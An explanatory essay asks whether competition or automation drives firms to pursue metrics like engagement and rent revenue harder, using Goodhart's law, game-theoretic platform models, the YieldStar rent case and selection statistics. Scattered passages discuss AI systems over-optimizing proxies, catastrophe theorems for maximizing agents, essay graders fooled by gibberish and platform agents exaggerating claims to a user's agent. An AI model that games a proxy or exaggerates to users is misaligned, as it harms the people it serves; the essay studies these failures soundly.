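# Competition versus automation as the cause of harder metric pursuit

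## The question and the terms it needs

Metric pursuit means using a measured number to steer decisions. Examples include a newspaper editor choosing the front page by expected sales, a trading desk sizing its bets by daily profit, and social media software ordering posts by predicted engagement (measured user activity such as time spent, clicks, likes and comments). The practice is old, but feeds, automated trading systems and ad exchanges (which auction advertising space while a page loads) appear to pursue their target numbers harder than the human-run organizations that did comparable work earlier.

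People disagree about why firms have come to pursue metrics harder. One possible reason is that software replaced human judgment. Another is that firms that held back lost users to competitors that didn't. A third is money, since advertisers pay for attention and a firm with market power can extract more from its users without losing many of them. More than one of these explanations may be true, which is a large part of why the question is hard to answer.

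### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants, such as clicks for reader satisfaction or test scores for education. People use proxies when the real thing is hard or impossible to measure, and Neth grants in *Against Proxy Optimization* that they can be useful for this reason. Problems tend to start when people make the proxy their target. A University of Bonn interview (2023) describes a scheme that paid rat catchers for each tail they delivered. Tailless rats were soon running about the city, presumably because the catchers had left them alive to breed, and a few people set up rat farms.

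Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with later rewording the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing that version.

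David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, and a feed that ranks articles by clicks could suffer from all of them. Clicks and satisfaction correlate imperfectly, so the most-clicked articles include some that were just lucky (regressional). The correlation may hold for ordinary articles but fail for the extreme ones at the top of the ranking (extremal). A change that raises clicks, such as a bigger button, may do nothing for satisfaction (causal). Publishers who learn how the ranking works will write headlines to suit it (adversarial). *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that both the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

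Pushing harder on a proxy doesn't always do harm. Suppose clicks equal satisfaction plus some error. If excellent articles outnumber articles with unusually large errors at the top of the ranking, choosing from the top still finds good articles. If the large errors dominate there, pushing clicks higher doesn't improve satisfaction, and in the worst case reduces it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls these the benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. Evidence that a metric is being pursued harder is therefore not automatically evidence that outcomes are getting worse, or vice versa.

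### Maximizing, and settling for good enough

Maximizing a metric means always choosing the available option that scores highest on it. Someone who settles for good enough stops at an acceptable score, or passes over a high-scoring option for a reason the metric leaves out.

Some well-known arguments for AI catastrophe depend on the AI being a maximizer. They start from the idea that human value is fragile. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) states this as the assumption that if you modify an accurate description of human values and optimize the world for the modified version, the resulting world will not be valuable by the original standard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and adopts the policy that scores highest on a fixed proxy for good outcomes. Under their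 conditions, a capable enough agent of this kind causes catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the same model, random or simple behavior is safe, and an agent whose capabilities are held to the right level produces valuable results.

Neth illustrates the mechanism with a small example that builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The value of the world is happiness plus beauty, resources are limited, and only happiness is measurable. Any resources still going to beauty could raise happiness a little further, so maximizing happiness means diverting all of them. How much harm this does depends on the starting point. From happiness and beauty of 3 each, a total of 6, it drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. From 2 each, a total of 4, it raises the total slightly.

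A common objection is that capable people and institutions don't behave like this. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes toward a goal without taking every effective opportunity to advance it. Humans are pseudo-agents, and an AI system could be one too. It could work to make Walmart profitable as a person with that job would, without any drive to take over the world for Walmart's sake. Grace also points out that if "AI" is replaced with "corporation", the usual argument for AI catastrophe would imply that corporations are an existential threat. Corporations cause real problems, but few people regard them as a threat of that kind. One might answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace replies that the original argument then has to mention these factors,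 since its conclusion would depend on them.

Researchers have also proposed systems that deliberately limit how hard they optimize. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes a quantilizer, which selects an action from some top fraction of the options rather than the single best one, as a maximizer would. Neth's "chill optimization" means pursuing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one, which works only if someone can tell when the decline starts.

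Algorithm-run organizations look like an exception to Grace's picture because they employ plenty of humans, yet routinely choose the top-scoring option in many of their decisions. If humans keep corporations from maximizing, this is roughly what one would expect after taking humans out of those decisions. But a reader's comment beneath Grace's essay offers another explanation, that competition favors goal-directed systems because software told to accumulate money will earn more than software told to behave like a human investor.

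Whether competition or automation is the cause affects how easily people could undo the result. In a reply to *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the researcher Carl Shulman expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse most of the manipulation that comes from click maximization at Facebook. That hope seems reasonable if crude software is the cause, but weaker if competition is, because companies with better software would still be competing with each other.

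The exception is limited because a feed that always shows the top-ranked post chooses among existing posts, while the agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem chooses among all possible policies. Feeds can show what makes an organization pursue a number harder, but they are far from demonstrating the theorem.

### Competition, automation and human moderation

Competition here means pressure from other firms that can take a firm's users, trades or revenue. This is different from wanting profit, since a monopolist wants profit too. Some of what firms gain under competition comes from business stealing, which means taking users or revenue from a competitor without increasing the total. Competition need not make firms pursue metrics harder. Competitive markets are among the mechanisms that can keep a proxy from drifting too far from its goal, according to a University of Bonn interview with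 a co-author of *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024). The likely reason is that customers who dislike the result can leave.

Automation means giving software a choice that a person used to make, such as which story to show next. Measuring more is not automation, because a newsroom can display live traffic figures and still have editors choose every headline.

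Human moderation, as distinct from content moderation on websites, is the restraint that people add to the pursuit of a target through discretion, conscience, habit or limited effort. Only some of it is admirable. An editor may bury a lurid story out of decency or fail to exploit it because the workday is over, and the metric is lower either way. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* includes the admirable kind in a simulated society whose members compete on an imperfect proxy but also have an intrinsic incentive, such as a moral one, that affects how they spend their effort.

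A person may be present or absent at three levels: choosing the metric, setting limits on its pursuit, and making each individual choice. The terms "human-run" and "algorithm-run" are too coarse to distinguish these levels. At a typical feed, executives decide to raise time spent. Managers set limits, such as a ban on some kinds of content or a cap on ad load (the share of posts that are advertisements). Software then makes the individual choices, far more of them than any staff could. Most of what people call automation happens at this last level.

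Restraint can move from one level to another. An editor's distaste for gore can become a written rule that software applies to every post, and the rule may be stricter than the editor was. But a rule can't cover a case nobody foresaw. Having a person make the individual choices doesn't guarantee restraint either, since a salesperson on pure commission makes every choice personally and may show very little.

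### Signs of harder pursuit

Nobody can read the intensity of metric pursuit off a dial, so evidence about it has to come from things an outsider could in principle observe. Four seem useful:

- The metric governs more decisions. Traffic figures once decided the placement of the lead story, say, and now decide the order of everything.
- The organization gives up more for it, such as accuracy, goodwill, staff time or revenue from elsewhere.
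- Decisions adjust faster when the number moves, in minutes where it used to take a quarter.
- Managers and staff make fewer exceptions.

A rise in the number itself is not on the list. Time spent on an app can go up because the videos got better.

Speed and consistency will nearly always count in favor of automation, almost by definition, since software reacts quickly and makes only the exceptions that someone wrote into it. Sacrifice is a fairer and more telling sign, because a firm that knowingly gives up something it values to raise a metric is pursuing that metric hard, whether people or software make the individual choices.

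### Two causes and four cases

Suppose someone combined these signs into a pursuit score and measured it in four otherwise similar organizations. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | No automation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| **No competition** | 10 | 25 |
| **Competition** | 20 | 60 |

The score is 50 points higher with both causes present than with neither. How much of that increase competition added depends on which cause came first. If competition came first, it raised the score from 10 to 20, adding 10 points. If it came after automation, it raised the score from 25 to 60, adding 35. Automation likewise added 15 points if it came first and 40 if it came second. Acting alone, the two causes add 10 and 15 points, so the other 25 appear only when both are present. Those 25 points are the interaction, a joint effect beyond the sum of the separate ones, and can't be attributed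 to either cause alone.

This is why "which one caused it?" may have no single answer. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in his 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). When two men both lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks shows how much he contributed. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar can't show who contributed more.

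Real data can show the same pattern. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures on lung cancer among workers. The risk was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Assuming neither exposure ever protects anyone, a worker who had both and developed cancer had about an 85% chance of not developing it without the smoking, and about a 79% chance of not developing it without the asbestos. If these chances are read as shares of the blame, they add up to 164%.

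Luo and colleagues make the shares add up by splitting responsibility equally wherever both causes were active. This gives smoking 51.77%, asbestos 45.57% and the worker's background risk the rest. With the invented scores, the same rule would give competition 22.5 points and automation 27.5. But the even split is a chosen convention about fairness, and more data on feeds would not confirm or refute it.

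The 25 points are also somewhat suspect, because a pursuit score has no natural unit. Competition doubles the score without automation and multiplies it by 2.4 with automation. If the two effects simply multiplied, the score with both would be 50, leaving only 10 points to explain. Any claim that competition and automation amplify each other therefore needs a stated scale.

### What evidence can still settle

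Narrower questions can be answered, such as how far the score would fall if one cause were removed. It would fall from 60 to 25 without competition, and from 60 to 20 without automation. Either change would undo most of the rise, but the two reductions overlap, so adding them would count part of the fall twice. These figures are more useful than a percentage share of blame to a regulator deciding where to intervene, or to AI developers wondering whether ending their race would make them more careful.

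Such numbers come from comparing cases that differ in one cause and match in the other. The effect of competition alone can be seen by comparing competing firms with sheltered ones when neither group has automation. If a firm automates while its rivals stay the same, comparing its behavior before and after shows what automation adds. When TikTok began drawing users away from feeds that already ran on software, competition changed while automation was largely in place. The best comparisons come from natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a ban or an outage changes one factor much as an experimenter would.

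A careless choice of cases can decide the answer in advance. If all the firms studied face fierce competition, competition can't explain any of the differences among them, and automation will look like the whole cause (20 against 60). The reverse happens if all the firms have automated (25 against 60). Lewontin made this complaint about heritability estimates, which describe the mix of genes and environments in one sample and may not hold for another. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that crediting one cause in a single case makes no sense, but allows that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. A finding that automation explains most of the difference among a hundred publishers could therefore be sound without establishing anything definite about Facebook.

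The grid also leaves out advertising revenue and market power, which would need a third dimension and eight cells, several of them probably empty in practice. The arithmetic assumes, as Luo and colleagues do, that neither cause brings about the other. Smoking doesn't expose anyone to asbestos, but competition may well lead a firm to automate. If a rival's arrival pushes a human-run monopolist to hand its choices to software, the score rises from 10 to 60. All 50 points then result from competition, even though most of them would not have appeared without the software.

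## The case that competition drove harder metric pursuit

People who blame competition for harder metric pursuit argue that a firm that holds back will lose business to rivals that don't. If one app stops sending manipulative notifications, its users don't necessarily gain free time, because other apps are still sending theirs. The restrained firm loses attention and then advertising revenue, so its managers must either give up their restraint or let the company shrink.

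Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, made this argument at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* hearing (2019). He said that because attention is limited, companies end up in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". In his account, the race begins with infinite scroll and pull-to-refresh, which works like a slot machine. It moves on to likes and follower counts, and then to algorithms, with companies competing over whose software best predicts what will keep people watching. On this account, firms automated because they were competing. Harris also blamed the advertising business model, so he didn't treat competition as the only cause.

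The argument doesn't depend on software. Harris reminded the senators that Fred Rogers, the children's television host, had testified to the same committee fifty years earlier about a race to the bottom that rewarded mindless violence on television. People chose those programs, so if that description is right, competition was weakening restraint well before anyone automated the choice of what to show next.

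Economists can treat restraint as something that managers spend profits on. Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) applied this idea to widely condemned conduct, including child labor and the manipulation of corporate earnings. When such conduct cuts costs, competition lowers prices and reduces business owners' incomes, so owners become less willing to pay for good conduct. Shleifer also suggested that competition might improve ethics in the long run, because it promotes growth and richer people are willing to pay more for good conduct. The owner of a free app similarly loses income when a rival draws away users' attention, even though the app has no price to lower.

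### A two-platform game

In an invented example, two apps, A and B, share 100 hours of attention, and each hour earns one unit of revenue. Each app can either hold back or escalate by adopting compulsive design, such as endless autoplay. Escalating costs an app 5 units in engineering and lost goodwill. If only one app escalates, it takes 15 hours from the other. The table shows what each app earns after costs.

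| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A 35, B 60 |
| **A escalates** | A 60, B 35 | A 45, B 45 |

If B holds back, A earns 60 by escalating and 50 by holding back. If B escalates, A earns 45 by escalating and 35 by holding back. A therefore earns more by escalating whatever B does, which makes escalation its dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both escalate and earn 45 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sets of managers could prefer moderation, for profit as well as conscience, but neither could achieve it without the other's cooperation.

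A's managers may also doubt that their restraint would protect many people. If A holds back while B escalates, users still spend 65 of their 100 hours on a compulsive app. That is better than all 100, as when both escalate, but A gives up 10 units by holding back.

Now suppose one company owns both apps. It earns 100 if both hold back, 95 if one escalates and 90 if both do. Moving hours from B to A gains it nothing, so it holds back. The technology, the users and the desire for profit are the same as before, so the escalation stops because the competition has been removed.

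This result depends on total attention being fixed. Suppose that each app's escalation also draws 10 hours from sleep or television. If the single owner escalates on both apps, it gets 120 hours and earns 110 after costs of 10. It would earn only 100 by holding back, so it escalates. Two competing apps would also escalate, earning 55 each, so competition would not change either app's design.

More generally, suppose that an app's escalation takes *s* hours from its rival, brings in *e* hours from outside and costs *c*. A competing app escalates if *s* + *e* is greater than *c*. A single owner of both apps escalates only if *e* is greater than *c*, because it gains nothing by moving hours from one of its apps to the other. Competition therefore changes the design only when *c* is between *e* and *s* + *e*. With fixed attention, that range is 0 to 15, so competition changes the design at the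 cost of 5. With the extra hours, the range is 10 to 25, so at a cost of 5 the single owner escalates too. If escalation cost 12, the single owner would hold back again while the competitors escalated, even though attention could still grow.

It is unclear how fixed the supply of attention is. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites Reed Hastings of Netflix, who said his company competes with anything people do to relax, including sleep. Harris told the senators that there is only so much attention, but he also described companies "fracking" for more of it by getting people to do three or four things at once. An hour taken from sleep benefits a monopolist as much as a competitor. The competition view should therefore be strongest in mature markets, where people already give their apps about as much time as they ever will, and weaker for the years when feeds were mostly displacing television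 and sleep.

### Firms that hold back may shrink

The game assumes that managers work out what is profitable and then do it. The competition argument can also hold without that assumption. Suppose that some apps are restrained, others are compulsive, and none of them changes. The restrained apps start with half of all usage and lose 2% of their remaining usage to the compulsive ones each month. After three years, they have about 24% of all usage. The typical hour online has become more compulsive, although no firm has redesigned its app.

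This is a selection argument, like the one in biology. It makes executives' good intentions less reassuring, because those with the strongest scruples may no longer be running large companies. The advantage can also compound. Harris noted that Google and Facebook reinvest their profits in better predictive models, so a firm that wins attention this year has more money to spend on winning it next year.

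But selection favors whatever keeps users, and compulsive design might not keep them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. A platform in this model can steadily raise engagement with one change after another until users abruptly quit, so its managers would get no warning from the metric. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) adds content creators, who can use tricks that raise engagement but make the content worse for users. Once creators have adapted to a feed that optimizes for engagement, users can end up worse off than if the feed had chosen content at random. The paper suggests that such a feed may fail to retain users in the long run in a competitive market.

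These possibilities are theoretical, and they help a restrained firm only if it survives long enough. If users take five years to tire of compulsive apps and the restrained firm runs out of money in three, selection still favors the compulsive apps. A firm with patient investors or other sources of income is more likely to last until users come back.

### Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms

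In the two-platform game, users never refuse to use an app. In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), they can refuse, so competition can help as well as harm. Platforms first choose how addictive to make their services. A user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and divides her time among them. She can join any number, but her total attention is capped, and she gives up other uses of the time she spends on them. The services are free, and platforms earn more when she spends more time on them.

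Addictiveness has a precise meaning here. It lowers the utility that the user gets from a platform at any given amount of use, so she has less reason to join. It also raises her marginal utility of attention, which is the benefit of spending slightly more time there, so once she has joined she stays longer. One formula with both properties is

*u*(*a*, *d*) = 1 − *e*^−(*a* − *d*)

where *a* is attention, *d* is addictiveness and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. For a user who spends one unit of attention, raising *d* from 0 to 0.3 lowers her utility from 0.63 to 0.50, while her marginal utility rises from 0.37 to 0.50. She likes the app less and finds it harder to put down.

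Ichihashi and Kim motivate this with habit formation. Past use raises the level of use a person needs to feel equally satisfied, and a more addictive service raises it further. A farsighted self decides whether to sign up, and a shortsighted self decides how long to scroll. The model therefore suits people who know they are susceptible and may stay off an app for that reason. It doesn't suit people who can join and use the app carefully, or people who don't foresee the problem.

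Competition has two opposing effects on how addictive platforms choose to be. A user who can fall back on other services loses less by refusing to join any one of them, so each platform has a reason to be less addictive. But each platform can also take time from the others by being more addictive, which is called business stealing. Which effect is stronger depends on how scarce attention is. The table gives the solution for the formula above when each unit of attention reduces the user's utility by 0.5 units, an example that Ichihashi and Kim plot.

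| Attention cap | Market | Addictiveness | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One platform | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | Two competing platforms | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One platform | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two competing platforms | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the user's attention is capped at 0.5, she gives a lone platform all of it even if the platform isn't addictive. The platform couldn't gain any more time by being addictive, so it chooses not to be. Two competing platforms can't increase her total time either, but each can increase its share by being addictive. Both therefore become somewhat addictive, and the user ends up worse off than under monopoly, even though she has a second service to enjoy.

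When the cap is 1, addictiveness does increase the total. The monopolist raises it until the user is barely willing to join, which leaves her with no net benefit. Competing platforms can't go that far, because she would drop one and spend the time on the other. Competition therefore makes the services less addictive in this case. For caps between the scarce and plentiful ranges, Ichihashi and Kim have no general result about which market is better for her.

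Comparing one platform with two also changes how many services the user has, so Ichihashi and Kim isolate competition by keeping the number of platforms the same. They compare rivals with platforms that maximize joint profit, much like the single owner in the two-platform game. Competition still increases addictiveness when attention is scarce enough, but not when it is plentiful. Under a technical condition on how valuable the first moments of attention are, adding enough platforms has the same effect as tightening the cap. That result may be the competition view's best explanation for why feeds would pursue engagement harder than older media. Older media also had rivals, but a phone makes a great many services compete for the same hour.

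The monopolist's restraint in the first row of the table is a little fragile. When addictiveness is free and wins no extra time, the monopolist has no reason to prefer zero, so the result has to assume that it chooses zero for the user's sake. That assumption is unnecessary if addictiveness costs money to develop, as it presumably does. When the cost is high enough, competitors choose more addictiveness than jointly run platforms would, however much attention is available. These competitors would also each earn more if all of them accepted a common cap on addictiveness, like the two apps that earn 45 each when they could have earned 50.

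Competition between platforms for attention resembles overfishing of a shared stock, except that users can decline to join a platform. A single owner of platforms may also exploit users more than competitors would, because users would have nowhere else to go, whereas a single owner of a fishery has good reason to conserve it.

Limits on total use reduce addictiveness in this model but don't eliminate it when there are several platforms, because they still compete for the time that remains. If a rule lowered the cap in the example from 1 to 0.5, two competing platforms would cut addictiveness from 0.16 to 0.05, and the user's net benefit would rise from 0.07 to 0.11. A suitable limit on each platform could bring addictiveness to zero, because no platform could then gain by taking time from another. Users wouldn't achieve this by setting their own limits. One person's limit is too small to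 affect platforms' designs, so each person prefers to keep the freedom to use more.

Charging users can remove the incentive to make services addictive. If platforms earn only a fee that doesn't depend on time spent, they set addictiveness to zero, since it would only reduce what people are willing to pay. Users aren't necessarily better off, because they now have to pay. With two platforms, a cap of 1 and no cost of spending attention, the same formula gives the user a net benefit of 0.56 from free, addictive services and 0.48 from paid ones that aren't addictive. This is because moving time from one addictive service to another is worth a lot to her, so each platform has to offer her more to stop her leaving.

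### Models in which competition helps users

Two changes to Ichihashi and Kim's assumptions make competition look much better. If the features that hold attention also improve the service, as a better search tool might, competitors improve their services more than a joint owner would. If the user can join only one platform, competing platforms set addictiveness to zero, because a platform she doesn't choose gets none of her time.

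Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, also assume that each user chooses one platform. Two platforms pick algorithms that learn which recommendations people like. Each platform tries to attract as many users as possible but gains nothing from keeping them longer. With a single user, competition gives her the best service that any available algorithm could provide, because if both platforms offered less, either could win her by offering the best.

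When there are many users, each may sensibly stay with a worse algorithm that has more data behind it, because recommendations improve as more people use a platform. Suppose an established platform gives each of its million users a benefit of 8. A rival's algorithm would give them 9 with the same data, but it can offer only 5 to the first person who switches, so everyone stays. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that competition still guarantees users at least what the best algorithm could achieve with one person's data, but quality could settle anywhere between that and the best that everyone's data together would allow. Making platforms share their data doesn't reliably fix this, because users would rather have others try out the uncertain recommendations.

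This result also weakens the selection argument. If an established platform can keep its users with an inferior algorithm, it could presumably keep them while being more restrained than its rivals. But a data lead would also protect a careless or exploitative platform, so managers would still need some other reason to show restraint.

For feeds, Ichihashi and Kim's assumptions seem closer to the truth. People use several social apps on the same day, and an app that sells advertising earns more from two hours of use than from one. Counting users makes more sense for a subscription service that earns the same fee however long people stay, so the argument that competition forces escalation is weaker there.

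Even where platforms compete for users, more competition doesn't always help those users. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), platforms choose which AI model to offer to users with different tastes. A new model that is strong overall can lead every platform to adopt it, leaving users with minority tastes worse off. Adding platforms can also hurt users, since some platforms may adopt weaker models to avoid competing directly. This harm comes from which models the platforms offer, and doesn't require any platform to make its service more compulsive.

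*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which an addictive rival leads a platform to show fewer ads. The model follows one app, called Instagram, and a user who opens it on 60% of days if her interest is moderate and 90% if it is high. Showing her what she likes raises her interest but sacrifices revenue at first. Initially, Instagram does slightly better by leaving her interest where it is, with a long-run payoff of 12.4, compared with 12.1 if it raises her interest.

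Then the rivals become more addictive. If the user skips Instagram for a day, she may get hooked on something else, so her chance of opening Instagram the next day falls by half. Each skipped day therefore loses Instagram more than it did before. Giving up some revenue to raise her interest now yields about 10.7, compared with about 9.4 for leaving it alone. Instagram chooses to raise it, and she ends up using the app on more than 80% of days.

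Users who see fewer ads may still be worse off. Calvano and colleagues describe the user with high interest as addicted, and Instagram's new policy as more addictive than its old one. Giving up revenue to increase use is also one of the clearer signs that a firm is pursuing engagement harder. Elsewhere in the paper, the same mathematics describes a user who comes back because she is more satisfied. Ichihashi and Kim separate liking a service from being unable to leave it, but Calvano and colleagues' model has a single score for both, so it can't show whether she is better off. The model also takes the rivals' behavior as given, so it shows how one firm responds to escalation but not how competition among several firms would end.

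*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that collects recommendations from several platforms' agents and picks one on the user's behalf. Platforms can exaggerate how relevant an item is, but they can't change the item itself. Without any check on credibility, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match every time. The claims then carry no information, so the user might as well choose at random.

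The user's agent can defend her by remembering how far each platform's past claims exceeded the value she got, and discounting its new claims accordingly. This takes time, because she can check only the item she consumes. Suppose there are ten platforms, all claiming to provide a value of 1. Her original platform always provides 0.5, another provides 1, and the remaining eight provide nothing. Over her first five choices she averages at most 0.3, less than the 0.5 she would have got by staying where she was. Zheng and colleagues prove that she comes out ahead after a number of choices proportional to the number of platforms, if a platform's exaggeration doesn't vary too much and the better options are good enough.

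The simulations were less encouraging than the theorem. In artificial markets, where value runs from 0 to 1, users gained an average of 0.048 over their original platform after 4,096 rounds, but about a third of them were worse off. In markets built from Amazon product data, credibility checks reduced the damage from exaggeration but produced no clear gain over staying on the original platform.

Competition is more likely to help in this model because a platform can't make an item more compulsive, and because the agent learns what an item was worth to the user after she consumes it. Feeds that use watch time to measure a video's value lack the second safeguard. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a user spends more time on a service because it has become worse for her, so an agent that learned from her viewing time would send her back to it.

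## The case that removing human judgment drove harder metric pursuit

Those who blame automation for harder metric pursuit argue that people tend to follow targets loosely. A manager whose job is to maximize revenue gets tired, goes home, notices when a result looks absurd, feels sorry for some customers and worries about being blamed. Software that makes the same choices follows only the target and whatever limits someone wrote down, and it applies them the same way every time. On this view, even a firm with no rivals would pursue its metric harder after automating.

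Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, call AI "even too efficient" at optimizing metrics. One of their examples is essay-grading software, which at least 22 US states were using. It rewarded measurable features such as sentence length and vocabulary, so computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. A teacher using the same grading guide would presumably have noticed within a sentence or two that the essays were meaningless.

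### Rent-setting software and "too much empathy"

Apartment rents are a clearer example of people holding back price increases. RealPage sells landlords software called YieldStar that suggests daily prices for vacant apartments. Jeffrey Roper, one of its main developers, told ProPublica in 2022 that leasing agents had too much empathy and were often peers of the people they rented to. This was one reason he wanted to move pricing decisions away from on-site staff. Another RealPage executive said very few property managers would raise rents by double-digit percentages within a month if they set prices by hand.

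After Camden Property Trust became an early user of the YieldStar software, its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, while its revenue grew by 7.4%. Another large landlord had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of its apartments occupied. Using the software, its managers found they could earn more at 95% by charging higher rents. To raise revenue, one company accepted more turnover and the other more vacancies, both of which they had previously avoided. This is one of the better signs that they were pursuing revenue harder.

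Some of the earlier restraint came from staff misjudging what people would pay, not from kindness. Camden's staff wanted to discount some Houston townhouses because construction had closed the street behind them. YieldStar suggested raising the rent instead, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected.

The rent case is also hard to attribute to automation alone, because YieldStar used private data on what nearby competitors charged. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 and found that pricing software made rents respond more to the market, with lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. That fits the automation view quite well. But their tests also favored a model in which landlords using the same software maximize their joint profit, which adds an average of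 $25 a month to the rent of each apartment. Some of the effect that seems to come from removing human empathy may therefore come from reduced competition.

### More decisions and faster feedback

Software can also apply a metric to choices that were never worth a person's time. It selects posts for a feed each time someone scrolls, and it can use predicted engagement to decide small things, such as when a notification arrives. Each choice may sacrifice very little, but there are so many that the losses can add up.

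Feedback also arrives sooner. Weekly sales figures give a magazine 52 readings a year, while hourly checks give a feed 8,760. Faster feedback favors metrics that move quickly. Thomas and Uminsky point out that clicks are much easier to measure than long-term effects, such as whether an investigative article helped readers understand a complicated issue. Software can therefore adjust toward clicks thousands of times before anyone learns how readers' trust has changed.

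### Choosing the best of many options

Software can also consider far more options for each choice than a person can. Suppose each option has a true value *V*, drawn from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The software measures only a proxy, *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an independent error with the same distribution, and picks the option with the highest *U*.

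Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. The proxy is the sum of true value and error, which are independent and standard normal, so its standard deviation is √2 and the winner's expected proxy score is √2 × *m*. Because value and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore *m*/√2, and the proxy overstates it by the same amount on average.

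No exact formula exists for *m*, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for small samples. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that works for samples of up to 100 million.

| Options searched | *m* | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
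|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Selection becomes more intense down the table, with no competitor present. The proxy's overstatement of the winner's quality grows from 1.09 to 3.44, yet the winner keeps getting better. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which more optimization increases real improvement and gaming in a fixed proportion. That proportion depends on the quality of the proxy, not on the power of the optimizer. If the correlation between proxy and value is *ρ*, the gaming share is 1 − *ρ*², which is one half here.

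The same model shows why a firm might automate even if it cared only about true value. If an editor with perfect judgment has time to read ten articles, the best of them has an expected value of 1.54. Software using the noisy proxy does better once it can search 42 articles.

Automation can raise the proxy score by following the metric more strictly or by searching more widely, and an example with invented numbers can separate the two effects. Suppose an editor picks the top-scoring article out of ten on six days out of ten, and on the other days chooses for reasons unrelated to the score. The editor's choices average a proxy score of 1.31. Software that always picks the top scorer averages 2.18 with the same ten articles and 4.58 with 1,000. Always following the score therefore adds 0.87, while widening the search adds 2.40. In this example, most of the restraint came from how little the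 editor could read, so even an editor who always picked the top scorer would be far behind software searching 1,000 articles.

Personalization raises the score again without any new articles. Suppose an article's score with a given reader is the sum of an appeal that all readers share and an appeal specific to that reader, both standard normal. If everyone sees the same front-page story, the best of 1,000 scores about 3.24 on average across readers. Choosing the best story for each reader raises the average to about 4.58. Editors can't choose separately for millions of people, but X (2026) describes a For You feed that does something similar. It gathers posts from accounts a user follows and from a global pool, predicts from the user's history how likely they are to like, reply to or otherwise act on each post, and ranks the posts by a weighted sum of those predictions.

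### When a few errors are enormous

True value keeps rising in the table because normal errors are rarely extreme. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains, a normal draw that is at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. A very high proxy score therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, one huge error can be the most likely explanation for a very high score.

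For example, suppose one article in 10,000 is a hoax with an enormous error, and the size of the error is unrelated to the article's value. The other articles are as before. A search of ten articles will almost never include a hoax, so the winner's expected true value is still about 1.09. A search of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, which reduces the expected value from 2.29 to about 2.07. A search of a million will include about 100 hoaxes, and the one with the biggest error will win. Its expected true value is about 0, the same as that of an article chosen at random.

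Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then selecting ever harder on the proxy brings expected true value back to the average across all options. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit. They also examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly encouraging for those models but is little evidence about clicks.

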